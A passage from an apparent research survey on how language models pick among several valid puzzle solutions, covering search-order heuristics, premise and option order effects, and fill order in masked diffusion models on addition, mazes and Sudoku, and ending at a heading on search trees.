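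The eighth procedure goes through the values instead, giving each one to the first entity that can take it.

Most puzzles do not separate all eight procedures. On the five-entity puzzle from the start, with lower-numbered values tried first, seven of the eight reach V1, V5, V2, V4, V3. The query-first search begins with E2, because the question is about E2's value, and gives it V1. That forces E1 to take V3 and leads to the other solution, after one dead end at E5. An answer of V1, V5, V2, V4, V3 is therefore evidence against the query-first search, but it does not help distinguish among the other seven.

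Hou and Tang used the models' answers to the 72 puzzles to form a hypothesis and choose one main procedure for each model. Static fewest-candidates-first fitted best for every model. They then drew 48 new puzzles with four or six solutions, prepared four presentations of each, and recorded all the predictions before the models answered. The main test used only presentations on which the model's main procedure and name order led to different solutions.

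| Model | Presentations | Answers matching fewest candidates | Answers matching name order | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 154 | 48% | 11% | 37 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 149 | 48% | 12% | 36 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 149 | 42% | 16% | 26 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 149 | | | 40 |

The fewest-candidates rule predicts answers clearly better than name order does. Name order does slightly worse than choosing at random among four or six solutions, which would match 17 to 25% of the time. In a check made after the main analysis, the fewest-candidates rule identified the most frequent answer on 63 to 69% of all 192 presentations, compared with about 21% for random guessing.

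The results were less consistent for finer distinctions. When static and dynamic counting led to different solutions, Qwen3-1.7B matched the static version 23 points more often, but the other two smaller models showed no clear difference. On presentations designed to distinguish between ways of breaking ties, the rule identified the most frequent answer only 32 to 55% of the time.

### What the procedures leave unexplained

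About 40% of the answers in the main test match neither procedure. To see how much all eight could explain together, Hou and Tang fitted a mixture. If *s*ₖ(*x*) is the solution that procedure *k* reaches on presentation *x*, and the puzzle has *B* solutions, the mixture gives solution *w* the probability

*p*(*w* | *x*) = Σₖ πₖ · 1[*s*ₖ(*x*) = *w*] + π_U / *B*.

The term in square brackets is 1 if procedure *k* reaches *w* and 0 otherwise. The weights πₖ and π_U sum to 1, and π_U is the weight on choosing uniformly among the solutions. Fitting to the earlier puzzles gave π_U values of 47% for Qwen3-1.7B, 28% for Olmo-3.1-32B and 48% for gpt-oss-20b. Most of the remaining weight went to the four fewest-candidates versions, and name order had no weight for any model.

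These weights do not measure how often a model runs each procedure. The uniform part accounts for answers the eight procedures miss, including any that follow a rule not among the eight. The mixture's predictions for the new puzzles were better than chance but far from exact. Its reported fit converts to a typical probability of about 25 to 30% for the answer a model gave, compared with 20% for uniform guessing.

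Some of the unexplained answers may come from a search that occasionally skips an option. Hou and Tang ranked each puzzle's solutions in the order in which a fewest-candidates search would reach them. When a model did not give the first solution on a six-solution puzzle, it gave the second 29 to 40% of the time, compared with the 20% expected if it had chosen at random among the other five. They fitted a search that makes such skips, and it predicted Qwen3-1.7B's answers better than the mixture did but predicted the other two models' answers worse.

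### Changing the order

The results so far are correlations between the model's answers and a procedure's predictions. To test whether order affects the choice, Hou and Tang replaced V1 to V5 with arbitrary words, so that no familiar numbering could guide the model, and declared the words in one order or its reverse. Reversing the declared order shifted answers by 38 to 42 percentage points towards the solution that the main procedure would now reach first. Reversing the order in which each entity's excluded values appeared had an effect of only 4 to 7 points.

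A search program should show this asymmetry because it tries values in their declared order but has to check every exclusion, wherever it appears. The experiment establishes that declared order influences which solution the model gives. But a rule that takes the earliest value still available and never revises a choice would respond to the same change in the same way.

Declared order also helps explain why models share defaults. When Hou and Tang relabelled the values so that the original name-order solution came as late as possible, two models' defaults moved to the same new solution on 64 to 75% of the puzzles, compared with 22 to 27% by chance. This would be unlikely if each model had memorised a favourite answer.

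In another experiment, they gave the models an order for the entities, the values or both, and asked them to keep the first choice that led to a complete solution. They chose orders whose first solution differed from both the fewest-candidates prediction and the name-order prediction, so that neither usual preference could produce the expected answer.

| Instruction | Movement towards the predicted solution, in points |
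|---|---|
| Entity order and value order | 39 to 72 |
| Entity order only | 38 to 83 |
| Value order only | 13 to 31 |

A template error in the logic grid puzzles showed how closely gpt-oss-20b's answers followed such wording. The prompt told models to fill the grid from the last house ("from House 3" or "from House 4") instead of from House 1. Where the two starting points predicted different solutions, 61% of gpt-oss-20b's answers matched the solution predicted by starting at the last house. After Hou and Tang corrected the instruction and reran the test, 77% matched the solution predicted by starting at House 1.

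So the models can largely follow an order they are given, but this does not show that they run the same kind of procedure without instructions. A model that usually recognises a familiar pattern could still search when the prompt describes the steps, just as it can follow other written procedures.

Varying the order at random also made the answers more diverse. Hou and Tang measured diversity as breadth,

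1 / (*B* Σ *q*(*w*)²),

where *q*(*w*) is the share of valid answers that give solution *w*. Breadth is 100% when all solutions are equally common and 100/*B* % when the model always gives the same one. Shuffling the value labels and the entities' facts for each request raised breadth by 28 to 39 points. Asking the model to choose a solution uniformly at random changed it by at most 2 points in either direction. On six-solution puzzles, the mixture had forecast gains of 34, 45 and 32 points for the three smaller models, and the actual gains were 36, 45 and 36. Forecasts this close are better support for an order-based explanation than the direction of the change alone, although the mixture put breadth too high both before and after shuffling.

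The way a board is presented affects leading models at least as strongly. Wang and colleagues reflected Sudoku and Minesweeper boards left to right, top to bottom or both ways, then mapped the answers back to the original cells. They compared the distributions of answers before and after reflection on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). People's answers changed by 0.21 on average, compared with 0.92 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.80 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.68 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. A program that scans the board in reading order and stops at the first legal cell would also change its answer after a reflection.

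But search order cannot easily explain what happened when Wang and colleagues outlined some of the valid cells in gold, along with an equal number of invalid ones. After this change, nearly all the model answers that had gone to other valid cells moved to outlined ones, compared with 44% of people's answers. The outlines carry no information about the puzzle, so they acted as a shallow cue for choosing among correct answers. These tasks need little or no search, and the prompt asked for the first correct answer that came to mind, so the cue may matter less on puzzles that require several dependent choices.

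### Order effects when only one answer is correct

Most earlier research on order used problems with a single correct answer, where an effect of order shows up as errors. In *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024) gave models logic problems with rules such as "If A then B" and asked for a proof. On problems that needed 12 rules, GPT-4-turbo's proofs were correct 96.5% of the time when the prompt listed the rules in the order of the proof, and 82% when the order was unrelated to the proof. For PaLM 2-L, an older Google model, accuracy fell from 88% to 65.5%.

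The errors seem to come from the models' tendency to use the rules in the order the prompt gave them. When the next rule did not yet apply, the models often invented a fact that made it apply. A program that searched for an applicable rule would skip that rule and return to it later. Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Verbalization*, found that models similarly struggled with unusual programming languages when a program ran in a different order from the one in which it was written.

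The effect is much smaller for some later models. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), shuffling the premises changed the accuracy of GPT models by at most 1.4 points. Rewriting the premises completely lowered accuracy by a further 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 for GPT-5, so those models were more sensitive to wording than to order. But *RiddleBench* (2025) found a clear effect on QwQ 32B, an open reasoning model, whose accuracy on puzzles about family relations fell from 42.5% to 35.8% when the clues were shuffled.

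The order of options in multiple-choice tests also affects models less when they reason before answering. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, put the correct option in position A for every question of a large English test, then repeated the test with it in B, C and D. When Qwen3-1.7B answered directly, its accuracy differed by 15.3 points between the best and worst positions. When the prompt asked it to think step by step, the gap was 5.1 points. For Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, the same instruction reduced the gap from 12.1 points to 2.7. Position had almost no effect on models that write long reasoning traces.

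Researchers disagree about whether models favour an option's position or its label. *GYROval* (2026) cites experiments in which the label had the larger effect, and others that found a preference for the most recent option. Hou and Tang removed part of this ambiguity by using arbitrary words for the values, so that the order of declaration could not match a familiar order such as V1, V2, V3.

Order effects on accuracy have declined, but order may still affect which solution a model gives when a puzzle has several. In training, a model loses reward if shuffling the premises leads it to make mistakes, but not if it switches from one valid solution to another. This may explain why recent models are so stable on questions with one answer yet change their choice when someone reflects a board.

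A model that gives the same answer when the order changes may still represent the order internally. In *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, Tao (2026) gave 16 small models chains of simple function rules in 50 different orders. More accurate models tended to have activations that separated the orders more clearly. The correlation was between 0.62 and 0.86, though at the harder setting it became inconclusive after Tao controlled for model size.

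### Counting candidates or counting mentions

The fewest-candidates rule predicts many defaults, but a simpler rule, starting with the entity that the facts mention most often, predicts exactly the same ones. Each exclusion fact in Hou and Tang's puzzles names one entity and removes one of its five values, so the most-mentioned entity always has the fewest candidates left. A model could start with that entity without working out how many values remain for it. More matches on puzzles like these cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

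An invented puzzle shows how to tell them apart. A, B and C each have a different value from 1 to 3, and the only other fact is "B is not 3". Suppose each procedure tries lower values first and breaks ties alphabetically. Candidate counting starts with B, which has two candidates, while A and C have three each. It assigns B = 1, then A = 2 and C = 3. Mention counting also starts with B, the only entity with a fact of its own, and reaches the same solution.

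We can now add the facts "A is not 4" and "A is not 5". They are redundant, because A could not have had those values anyway. Candidate counting still gives (2, 1, 3). But A now appears in two facts and B in one, so mention counting starts with A and gives (1, 2, 3).

Name order also gives that solution, so a model that switched to it might just be following name order. Adding the redundant facts to C instead avoids this problem, because mention counting then visits C, then B, then A, and gives (3, 2, 1).

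| Order of visiting | Only "B is not 3" | With two redundant facts about A | With two redundant facts about C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest candidates | (2, 1, 3) | (2, 1, 3) | (2, 1, 3) |
| Most mentions | (2, 1, 3) | (1, 2, 3) | (3, 2, 1) |
| Name order | (1, 2, 3) | (1, 2, 3) | (1, 2, 3) |

Facts about values that do not exist might distract a model for other reasons. Researchers could also repeat a genuine fact, or combine several into one sentence, such as "E1 is in neither V2 nor V4". Combining facts reduces the number of mentions without changing the candidates. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) uses a related design to study how models make comparisons, such as which of two mountains is taller. The researchers suspected that models favour the more famous mountain, so they made it the right answer in half of the questions.

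Sudoku provides some indirect evidence, because no sentence in the prompt lists facts about a particular cell. Wang and colleagues tested whether the number of digits still possible in a cell predicted which legal cell a model would choose for a given digit. They found no clear relationship for any of the three models. The models did favour cells in a row, column or box that had few other places for the digit, so they seem to prefer tightly constrained positions in a way that the number of candidates per cell does not capture. The estimates are very uncertain because they come from 20 puzzles, and the models had to place only one digit, not solve the whole puzzle.

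Even if the mention-counting explanation is right, the model could be using the counts to guide a search rather than as a substitute for one. Adding redundant facts can show which cue sets the order, but a separate test is needed to show whether the model ever returns to an earlier choice.

### Greedy choice and dead ends

A greedy rule, which takes the earliest available value and never revises a choice, makes the same choices as a search until the first dead end. Early dead ends are impossible in Hou and Tang's puzzles because the facts exclude only pairings that occur in no solution. Any first choice from the remaining candidates can lead to a complete solution, so only a combination of choices can fail. Visiting the most constrained entities first makes such failures even rarer.

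Some of the search paths in their study contain dead ends, yet the three smaller models gave valid answers to the unmodified prompts 91 to 100% of the time. A rule that stops when it gets stuck is therefore unlikely to explain the results. But a model could choose greedily and then repair its answer, which differs from backtracking.

In another invented puzzle, A, B and C again have different values from 1 to 3, and the only other fact is "C is not 3". In name order, A gets 1 and B gets 2, which leaves no permitted value for C. Depth-first search returns to B, changes it to 3 and gives C the value 2, so the solution is (1, 3, 2). A patching rule might instead give C its lowest permitted value, 1, and move A to the unused value, 3, which produces another valid solution, (3, 2, 1). Fewest-candidates-first begins with C and reaches (2, 3, 1) without a dead end, so the puzzle can show which method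 a model uses when it gets stuck only if the model follows name order.

Researchers could test this by telling a model to follow a search order that leads to a dead end, then checking whether its answer matches the solution reached by backtracking. If the order leads to no dead end, a matching answer would show only that the model can follow the order.

*Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues, 2026) includes a suitable design for satisfiability problems with two conditions per clause. Setting every variable to true satisfies one half of the formula, and setting them all to false satisfies the other. One more clause links a variable from each half and contradicts these easy choices. This clause can go anywhere in the list without changing whether the problem has a solution. A solver that commits to values as it reads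 would have to revise them when the clause comes late, but one that reads the whole list first would not.

### Logic grid puzzles

Answers also concentrate on the default in the logic grid variants, which test whether the pattern in the artificial five-entity puzzles extends to puzzles in ordinary language. On variants with four solutions, the default made up 65 to 78% of valid answers, compared with 35% for random choice. Reversing the declared order of the values moved answers by 33 to 41 points, and specifying a search order moved them by 27 to 54.

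The variants provide less evidence about which procedure produces the default. Hou and Tang considered searches that fill the grid house by house, attribute by attribute, or by fewest remaining candidates. All three return the same solution on 41 of the 48 unmodified puzzles. A house-by-house search predicted 72% of the defaults that pairs of models shared, compared with about 40% for random guessing, but the other two searches make the same predictions on most of these puzzles.

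Order also explains less here. After Hou and Tang shuffled the values, attributes and clues, each model still gave its default 11 to 13 percentage points more often than the fitted mixture forecast. The evidence suggests that the models were not recalling the published ZebraLogic solutions, each of which remains valid after clues are removed. After shuffling, the models gave the published solution about as often as forecast, and it accounted for 33% of the defaults they shared, compared with the 42% expected from random choice. Some other property of the puzzles must favour these answers, perhaps the wording of the clues or the deductions that the clues make easiest.

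### Dead ends and commitment in the traces

Hou and Tang also checked whether traces get longer as dead ends increase, as they should if the model searches in writing. They used 31,589 valid answers that matched the prediction of the model's main procedure. For Olmo-3.1-32B and gpt-oss-20b, traces were about 2% longer for each dead end the procedure would meet. For Qwen3-1.7B, the estimate was about 1%, but the data were also compatible with no effect. They found no relationship between trace length and the number of dead ends in a name-order search for any model.

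This is weak support for search. The analysis accounted for the number of solutions, but other features of a puzzle could affect both dead ends and length. Comparing versions of the same puzzle that differed only in their value labels controls for many of these features, and dead ends were clearly related to length in only one of six such comparisons. The models may also use a procedure with different dead ends from the ones counted, or use most of their text to check facts, which would make the extra text from a failed attempt hard to detect.

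They also examined when the answer becomes settled. For 24 puzzles per model, they took one valid response, cut its trace at every tenth of its length and had the model continue 16 times from each cut. They measured commitment as the share of continuations that end in the original solution. The continuations have to include randomness because, as *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) explains, a model that always picks its most probable token would reproduce the rest of its original text, and its answer would appear fixed from the start.

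Commitment built up over much of the trace. On six-solution puzzles, the median response first reached 90% commitment 70% of the way through the trace for Qwen3-1.7B and Olmo-3.1-32B, and 80% of the way through for gpt-oss-20b. Commitment also rose around the first trial, when the model writes something like "Suppose E4 = V2". From the cut just before this trial to the cut just after it, commitment increased by 44 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 18 for Olmo-3.1-32B and 11 for gpt-oss-20b.

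These increases suggest that the text around the first trial influences the answer, since the continuations differ only in how much of the original trace they include. But that text also contains deductions, and the cuts are a tenth of the trace apart. An increase would also occur if the model wrote down an option it was already about to choose and then followed its own text.

The models' first trials only partly match the predicted search. The first assignment a model tried was the one its main procedure would try first in 18 of 23 responses from Olmo-3.1-32B, 13 of 24 from Qwen3-1.7B and 10 of 24 from gpt-oss-20b. Most gpt-oss-20b traces start with a different assignment, even though the same procedure predicts the model's final answers far better than name order does. The model may reach the predicted solution by a different route, or explore options internally before writing one down.

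Hou and Tang also had the models answer without written reasoning. They supplied the beginning of the answer, "FINAL: E1=", and allowed 48 more tokens. The share of valid answers fell by 57 to 86 points. The advantage of the fewest-candidates prediction over name order also fell, by 49 points for Olmo-3.1-32B, 50 for gpt-oss-20b and 98 for gpt-oss-120b. Since this advantage cannot exceed 100 points, at most about 2 points of it remained for gpt-oss-120b, and it may have reversed.

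This would fit with the models choosing their order as they write the trace. But the supplied text also forced them to give E1 a value first, so a model that would otherwise have started with E4 could not. Diffusion models do not have this constraint because they can fill blanks in any order.

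## The order in which diffusion language models fill in an answer

A masked diffusion model starts from an answer made entirely of blanks and fills them in over many forward passes. In training, a program draws a random number λ between 0 and 1 for each text and hides each token with probability λ. The network learns to predict the hidden tokens from the visible ones on both sides. Because λ varies, the network trains on texts with only a few tokens hidden and on texts with almost all of them hidden.

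When the model answers a question, each forward pass gives a probability for every possible token at every blank. A separate rule then decides which blank to fill. The usual rule is confidence decoding, which defines the confidence at blank *i* as the probability of the network's top prediction there:

*c*ᵢ = max over tokens *v* of *p*(*v* at *i* | visible tokens).

The program fills the blank whose top prediction has the highest probability, then runs the network again with that token visible. Suppose the network gives 0.98 to a 4 in one Sudoku cell and 0.55 to a 7 in another. The program writes the 4 first. If the 4 rules out the other candidate for the second cell, the next pass may give the 7 a probability of 0.97, and the program then writes the 7. Many systems fill several blanks per pass to save time. In the standard procedure, the program does not change a token after writing it.

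Because a diffusion language model can fill in blanks in any order, researchers can record the pass in which each token appeared and compare that order with the steps of a solver. Similar orders may not mean that the model solves the puzzle as the solver does.

### Measuring the order

Zhong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, measured how closely the fill order follows the text from left to right. They used Kendall's tau, a standard statistic for comparing two rankings. Take a text of *n* tokens and any two of them. The pair is concordant if the program filled the earlier token in an earlier pass, and discordant if it filled the later token first. With *C* concordant and *D* discordant pairs,

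τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*n*(*n* − 1)/2).

Filling from left to right gives 1, filling from right to left gives −1, and a random order gives about 0.

They applied this to LLaDA2-flash, a diffusion model with 100 billion weights. It generates text in blocks from left to right, so only the order within a block can vary. Within blocks, tau was above 0.8 on mathematics, reasoning and code. It was lower on language understanding and tool-calling tasks, and near zero when the model got stuck repeating itself. It also dipped at transitions in the text, such as when the model moved from one answer option to the next.

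So on reasoning problems this model mostly writes from left to right, although it doesn't have to. Values near zero are harder to interpret because two tokens filled in the same pass are neither concordant nor discordant. A model that filled a whole block at once would score 0 without having any order. Zhong and colleagues found that repetitive outputs had five to seven times as many tokens per pass as normal ones, which probably explains part of the repetitive outputs' low tau.

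For Sudoku, they describe a different pattern, in which the model fills in easier blanks first and uses them to settle harder ones. However, the Sudoku results they give are accuracies, which don't show which cells were filled first. After ten rounds of training on 50 puzzles, the diffusion model Dream-7B solved 80 of 100 new ones, while the left-to-right model Qwen3-8B solved 55 after fifty rounds. This suggests that it helps to fill in blanks in any order or to use context from both sides.

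*Scheduling Thoughts* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that measurement for another model. It compares the model's fill order with an expert's solving order instead of with text position, and treats equally easy moves as interchangeable. On 2,000 puzzles, tau averaged 0.51 under confidence decoding and about 0 when the program chose cells at random. So at least that model does tend to fill in easier cells first.

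### Text position and easy-looking blanks

The order in which digits appear in an answer can be the reverse of the order in which they depend on each other. In 2748 + 1637 = 4385, the last column adds to 15, so a model can write 5 and carry 1 to the next column. A model that works this way fills in 5, 8, 3 and 4, from right to left. All six pairs of digits are discordant, so tau is (0 − 6)/6 = −1, even though the model writes each digit as soon as it has the information it needs. Filling in the same answer from left to right gives a tau of 1, but the model then has to anticipate the carry into the first digit while the columns to its right are still blank.

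Zhong and colleagues describe the high tau on reasoning tasks as the model following a causal chain from left to right. People usually write premises before conclusions, so in most text the causal order matches the left-to-right order, and we can't tell from tau which one the model is following.

Comparing the fill order with an expert's order removes this problem but leaves another, because confidence decoding selects easy-looking blanks by construction. A network might learn only to exclude the digits already present in a cell's row, column and box, and spread its probability evenly over the rest. Its confidence in a cell with *k* candidates would then be 1/*k*. Confidence decoding would fill the cell with the fewest candidates, recount and continue. Apart from ties, this is the dynamic fewest-candidates-first order, even though the network never explores the consequences of a digit and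 the program never takes one back.

We would therefore expect the fill-in order to match that solver rule whether the network searches internally or only counts candidates. Researchers have to change the order to find out whether it contributes to the answer.

### One network, two orders

Kim and No (2026), in *The Confidence Shortcut*, did this for addition, where the dependencies are known in advance. A column whose two digits add up to 8 or less never passes on a carry, one whose digits add up to 10 or more always does, and one whose digits add up to exactly 9 does so only if it receives one. A carry chain is an unbroken run of columns whose digits add up to 9, and the chain head is the column immediately to the left of that run.

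In 5268 + 1734 = 7002, the two middle columns form a chain because each adds up to 9 and so passes on any carry it receives. The column at the head of the chain, 5 + 1, gives 7 because the last column, 8 + 4, sends a carry all the way through. If the 8 were a 3, there would be no carry and the sum would be 6997. The first digit of the answer therefore depends on the last column.

Most sums do not test this dependency. Two random digits add up to 9 one time in ten, so a rule that looks only *w* columns to the right cannot determine the carry with probability 10⁻ʷ, or for one digit in a thousand when *w* is 3. A network could therefore do very well on ordinary sums with a rule that fails on long runs of columns that each add up to 9.

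Kim and No trained a two-layer network with 350,000 weights on 20,000 sums of 32-digit numbers, using ordinary random masking. They had the same network fill in answers in two orders, by confidence and from the last digit to the first. The second order gives the network only the sequence of positions, not any correct digits or carries. Both orders gave perfect results on 10,000 ordinary sums. On sums with a chain of at least 28 columns, the network got every answer right when it worked from the last digit to the first, but got 0.8% wrong when it filled in digits by confidence.

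The order matters because it changes what the network has to compute in one pass. If the program fills in the answer from right to left, each digit shows whether there is a carry into the next column. In the example, the column to the right of the chain head contains 2 and 7, so a 0 in its answer means that it received a carry and passed one to the chain head. If the program fills the chain head first, the network has to trace the carry across all the blank columns at once.

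### Training that reinforces the preference

An error rate of 0.8% is small, but some developers train models specifically for confidence decoding because random masking produces many partial answers that the decoder would never reach. Kim and No tested two such methods. PUMA trains the network on partial answers in which the filled positions are those with the highest confidence. PAPL keeps random masking but gives more weight to tokens that the network already predicts well.

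The PUMA network solved 99.9% of ordinary sums. On chains of at least 28 columns, it made errors on 9.2% of sums under confidence decoding, compared with 0.8% for the network trained with random masking. Filling from the last digit removed all of these errors, so the PUMA network could still compute each digit once the neighbouring digit was filled in. The PAPL network also solved 99.9% of ordinary sums, but it solved only about 3% of the long-chain sums, whether it filled in digits by confidence or from the last digit. The PUMA network's small size does not explain its errors, since a version 26 times larger failed on 27% of the long chains.

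Kim and No examined 2,281 long-chain cases for each of the random-masking and PUMA networks and found 350 failures, all of which included a wrong digit at the chain head. The PUMA network filled in the chain head before any digit of the chain in 751 cases (32.9%), compared with 0.2% of cases for the random-masking network.

All 751 of these early digits fit one local rule, which is to assume that the carry into a column equals the carry out of it. For example, 5 + 1 produces no carry, so the rule sets the incoming carry to zero and gives 6. The assumption, and therefore the digit, was right in 441 cases and wrong in the other 310.

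The 441 correct digits are weak evidence about the mechanism, because proper carrying and the local rule both produce them. The two methods predict different digits in the other 310 cases, and the network followed the local rule every time.

The same weakness appears in LLaDA-8B Base, a language model with 8 billion weights pretrained on 2.3 trillion tokens of text. Kim and No showed it four worked sums and then 200 new ones with a chain of 28 columns. Confidence decoding failed on 17 of the new sums (8.5%), and filling from the last digit failed on none. In 15 of the 17 failures the chain head was wrong, and the model had filled it in with an average probability of 0.96 while about half of the chain was still blank. Confidence decoding still did far better than a random order, which failed on more than half of the sums.

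### Mazes and the cost of an informed order

Kim and No repeated the comparison on mazes with exactly one path from start to goal. The network has to label every open cell as on or off that path. Inside a long corridor, a cell on the path looks just like a cell in a side passage, so a local rule cannot distinguish them.

The alternative order came from dead-end filling, a classic way to solve a maze. A dead end that is neither the start nor the goal cannot be on the path, so a program removes it. This can expose a new dead end, so the program repeats the step until only the path remains. The decoder had the network label the removed cells in the order of removal, and then the path. The table gives the share of problems solved completely on the longest chains and corridors.

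| Training method | Sums, by confidence | Sums, last digit first | Mazes, by confidence | Mazes, dead ends first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random masking | 99.2% | 100% | 93.0% | 100% |
| PUMA | 90.8% | 100% | 67.5% | 98.5% |
| PAPL | 2.6% | 3.0% | 56.0% | 100% |

The improvement on mazes is larger, but it is weaker evidence about the network's own abilities, because an outside program has to solve each maze to find the dead-end order. The last-digit-first order, by contrast, is the same for every sum and carries no information about the answer. By the time the network labels a dead end, all but one of its neighbours are walls or cells already labelled as off the path. The network therefore only has to check a cell's neighbours to label it, because the program has already done the elimination.

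Filling in an answer in the order the task's logic suggests did not always help. On mazes whose longest corridor was at least 30 cells, the randomly masked network scored 98.8% when it filled in the answer in order of confidence and 95.0% when it filled in dead ends first. In nested calculations, such as the maximum of several smaller results, filling in the inner results before the outer ones barely changed that network's score.

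Kim and No also let the program reopen filled blanks, which is the closest these models come to backtracking. On the longest carry chains, three methods that reopen blanks during generation raised the PUMA network's accuracy from 90.1% to at most 93.1%. A fourth method, which learns to judge the quality of each token, reached 95.1%. Accuracy reached 99.9% only when the program checked the finished answer. It hid each of the 33 digits in turn, replaced the least plausible one and repeated the process.

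The same check raised accuracy on mazes only slightly, from 67.5% to 68.5%. The wrong cells in a maze usually form one continuous stretch, so if the program hides one of them, its neighbours still support the mistake. A search program would abandon the whole stretch at once, because it keeps a record of the choice that led to it.

### Why a solver's order can hurt on Sudoku

The result on Sudoku was the opposite. Kim and No trained a network on about 570,000 hard puzzles and measured the share of blank cells it filled correctly. With ordinary random masking in training, the network got 62.9% right under confidence decoding and 56.5% right in a random order. They then imposed the order of a solver that fills forced cells, guesses in the cell with the fewest candidates when none is forced, and backtracks after a contradiction. Accuracy was 57.8%, barely better than with a random order. PUMA,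 which had hurt performance on addition, raised accuracy under confidence decoding to 75.3%.

The solver's order fails because it leaves out most of the solver's work. Suppose a cell can hold 3 or 8. The solver tries 3, follows the consequences for twenty cells, reaches a contradiction, then goes back and writes 8. Kim and No deleted failed branches from the recorded sequence, so it shows only that the cell should be filled at that point. The network has to choose between 3 and 8 when the solver had not yet determined which was correct. If it does no better than chance, it gets three such cells right with probability 1/8, and each wrong digit gives it false information about later cells.

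The fewest-candidates rule helps a solver detect wrong choices early, but a decoder that never undoes a choice can't use that information. Such a decoder does better to first fill the cells its network is likely to get right, and the network's confidence can reflect patterns that a count of candidates misses.

Xu and colleagues found the same thing with a model of about one billion weights and easier puzzles. The model solved 76.6% of the puzzles when it followed an order based on human solving logic and 82.0% with confidence decoding. After further training on the human order, it solved 97.8%. This fits the success of left-to-right Sudoku models trained on a solver's steps. Training on a solver's order can work very well, but imposing that order on a model trained without it may reduce accuracy.

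### Learning when to fill each blank

Xu and colleagues also trained a small second network to choose the order while the main model stayed fixed. For a correct answer *x* and an order *i*₁, *i*₂, …, *i*ₙ, the reward is

*R* = Σₜ log *p*(*x* at *i*ₜ | correct tokens at *i*₁, …, *i*ₜ₋₁).

An order scores well if the model gives each correct token a high probability at the step where that token is filled in. Using an order learned from 1,000 puzzles, the model solved 91.8% of new ones, almost ten percentage points more than it did with confidence decoding.

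The model started with cells that had only one candidate, much as a person would. It is unclear how closely it followed the expert order after that. Xu and colleagues report an average tau of 0.735 against the expert order, but they also report that only 59% of the puzzles had a positive tau. Both figures cannot be right if the average covers all the puzzles, because tau cannot exceed 1 and the average could therefore be at most 0.59.

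The formula also limits what we can infer from a learned order. A perfect predictor would provably do equally well in any order. On a puzzle with one solution, it would give every correct digit a probability of 1 from the start, and *R* would be 0 whichever cell came first. Order matters only when the model's predictions are imperfect. The best order therefore depends on where this model predicts poorly, and another model could need a different one for the same puzzle.

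A network can contain information about a good order even when its confidence doesn't reflect it. Kim and No trained a probe on the activations to recognise which blank digits had an incoming carry already determined by the neighbouring column, then let the probe choose which position to fill next. The PUMA network went from 141 to 180 correct sums out of 180, and LLaDA-8B from 165 to 179. But the same method can hurt a network with the same architecture as one it helps. The randomly masked network fell slightly, from 175 to 167, and the PAPL network fell from 74 to 43.

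### Early commitment to cells that need search

Digits filled too early also cause errors in Sudoku. In *Hierarchical Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Gupta, Satwik and colleagues (2026) sorted cells into six priority levels, with higher priority for cells that take fewer rounds of simple deduction to settle. The lowest level contains cells that take six or more rounds and cells that simple deduction can't settle, for which a solver would have to search. Their model learns to predict the level of each blank and tends to fill high-priority cells first. Its accuracy on the lowest level was 86.6%, compared with 78.8% for an ordinary diffusion model, which was already above 96% on every other level.

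They examined 287 puzzles that the new model solved in all three runs and the ordinary model solved in none. In 131 of them (45.6%), the ordinary model made its first error in a cell that needs search, which it filled early, while the new model filled the same cell only when one candidate remained. In one puzzle, the ordinary model filled such a cell in the second round, when seven digits were still possible, and the new model left it blank for more than twenty rounds.

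These puzzles show how early commitment leads to failure, but not how often, because Gupta and colleagues selected the ones on which their model did better. The new model was also trained differently, so the order alone may not explain the improvement. Postponing a cell until deduction settles it is also a way to avoid searching, not a form of search. When every remaining cell has at least two candidates, the model still has to fill one of them first.

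Instead of waiting, a decoder can keep several competing partial answers. Shen, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving Diffusion Language Model Decoding through Joint Search in Generation Order* that confidence decoding follows only one path. It often does best when each method gets one attempt, but its attempts resemble one another. On a set of competition mathematics problems, 256 attempts with confidence decoding produced at least one correct answer for about 40% of the problems, compared with about 80% for the same number of attempts in random or left-to-right order.

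Their own program keeps a fixed number of partial answers, extends each in several ways by varying both which position it fills and which token it puts there, and discards those the model scores as least likely. Compared with confidence decoding, it raised accuracy by 3.1 to 7.9 percentage points on four benchmarks. The largest gain came on Countdown, the number game used in *Stream of Search*, where early choices can lead to a dead end. The model supplies the predictions and the scores, but the outside program keeps track of the alternatives. If the model had already been comparing them reliably within each pass, the program would have had less room to improve accuracy.

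### Testing whether the order matters

A causal test of fill order keeps the trained network fixed, changes only the order, and measures errors on problems where a shortcut and a sound procedure give different answers. Gupta and colleagues also changed the network, so better predictions could explain their result. Ordinary problems, such as Kim and No's 10,000 sums, can't distinguish a shortcut from a sound procedure because both give the same answers. Xu and colleagues fixed the model and changed the order, but they scored whole puzzles, so their result shows that order affects accuracy but not which rule the model uses when it makes mistakes.

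The two orders should also fill the same number of blanks per pass, so that the network gets the same amount of computation, and neither should carry information about the solution. The addition experiment meets both conditions, but the maze experiment fails the second. Each problem should have only one solution, so that changing the order cannot lead to a different valid answer.

For Sudoku, researchers could pick puzzles in which one cell has two candidates and the wrong one causes a contradiction only many steps later. They could then impose two fixed orders that differ only in whether that cell is filled before or after the cells that determine it. If the network fills the cell correctly only when it comes later, it relies on the filled cells for its reasoning. If it fills the cell correctly even when it comes first, it has determined the digit within a single forward pass. It could have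 done so by internal search or by using a learned pattern, and researchers could not tell which from the fill order alone.

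## Search trees recovered from written reasoning

An ordinary language model must write its answer from left to right, so the order of the tokens in the answer reveals little about how it chose. The reasoning trace can reveal more, because the model may name the options it considers and follow some of them several steps ahead. Researchers can arrange these options in a tree, measure how widely and deeply the model explored, and check whether its final choice fits what it found.

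### From text to tree

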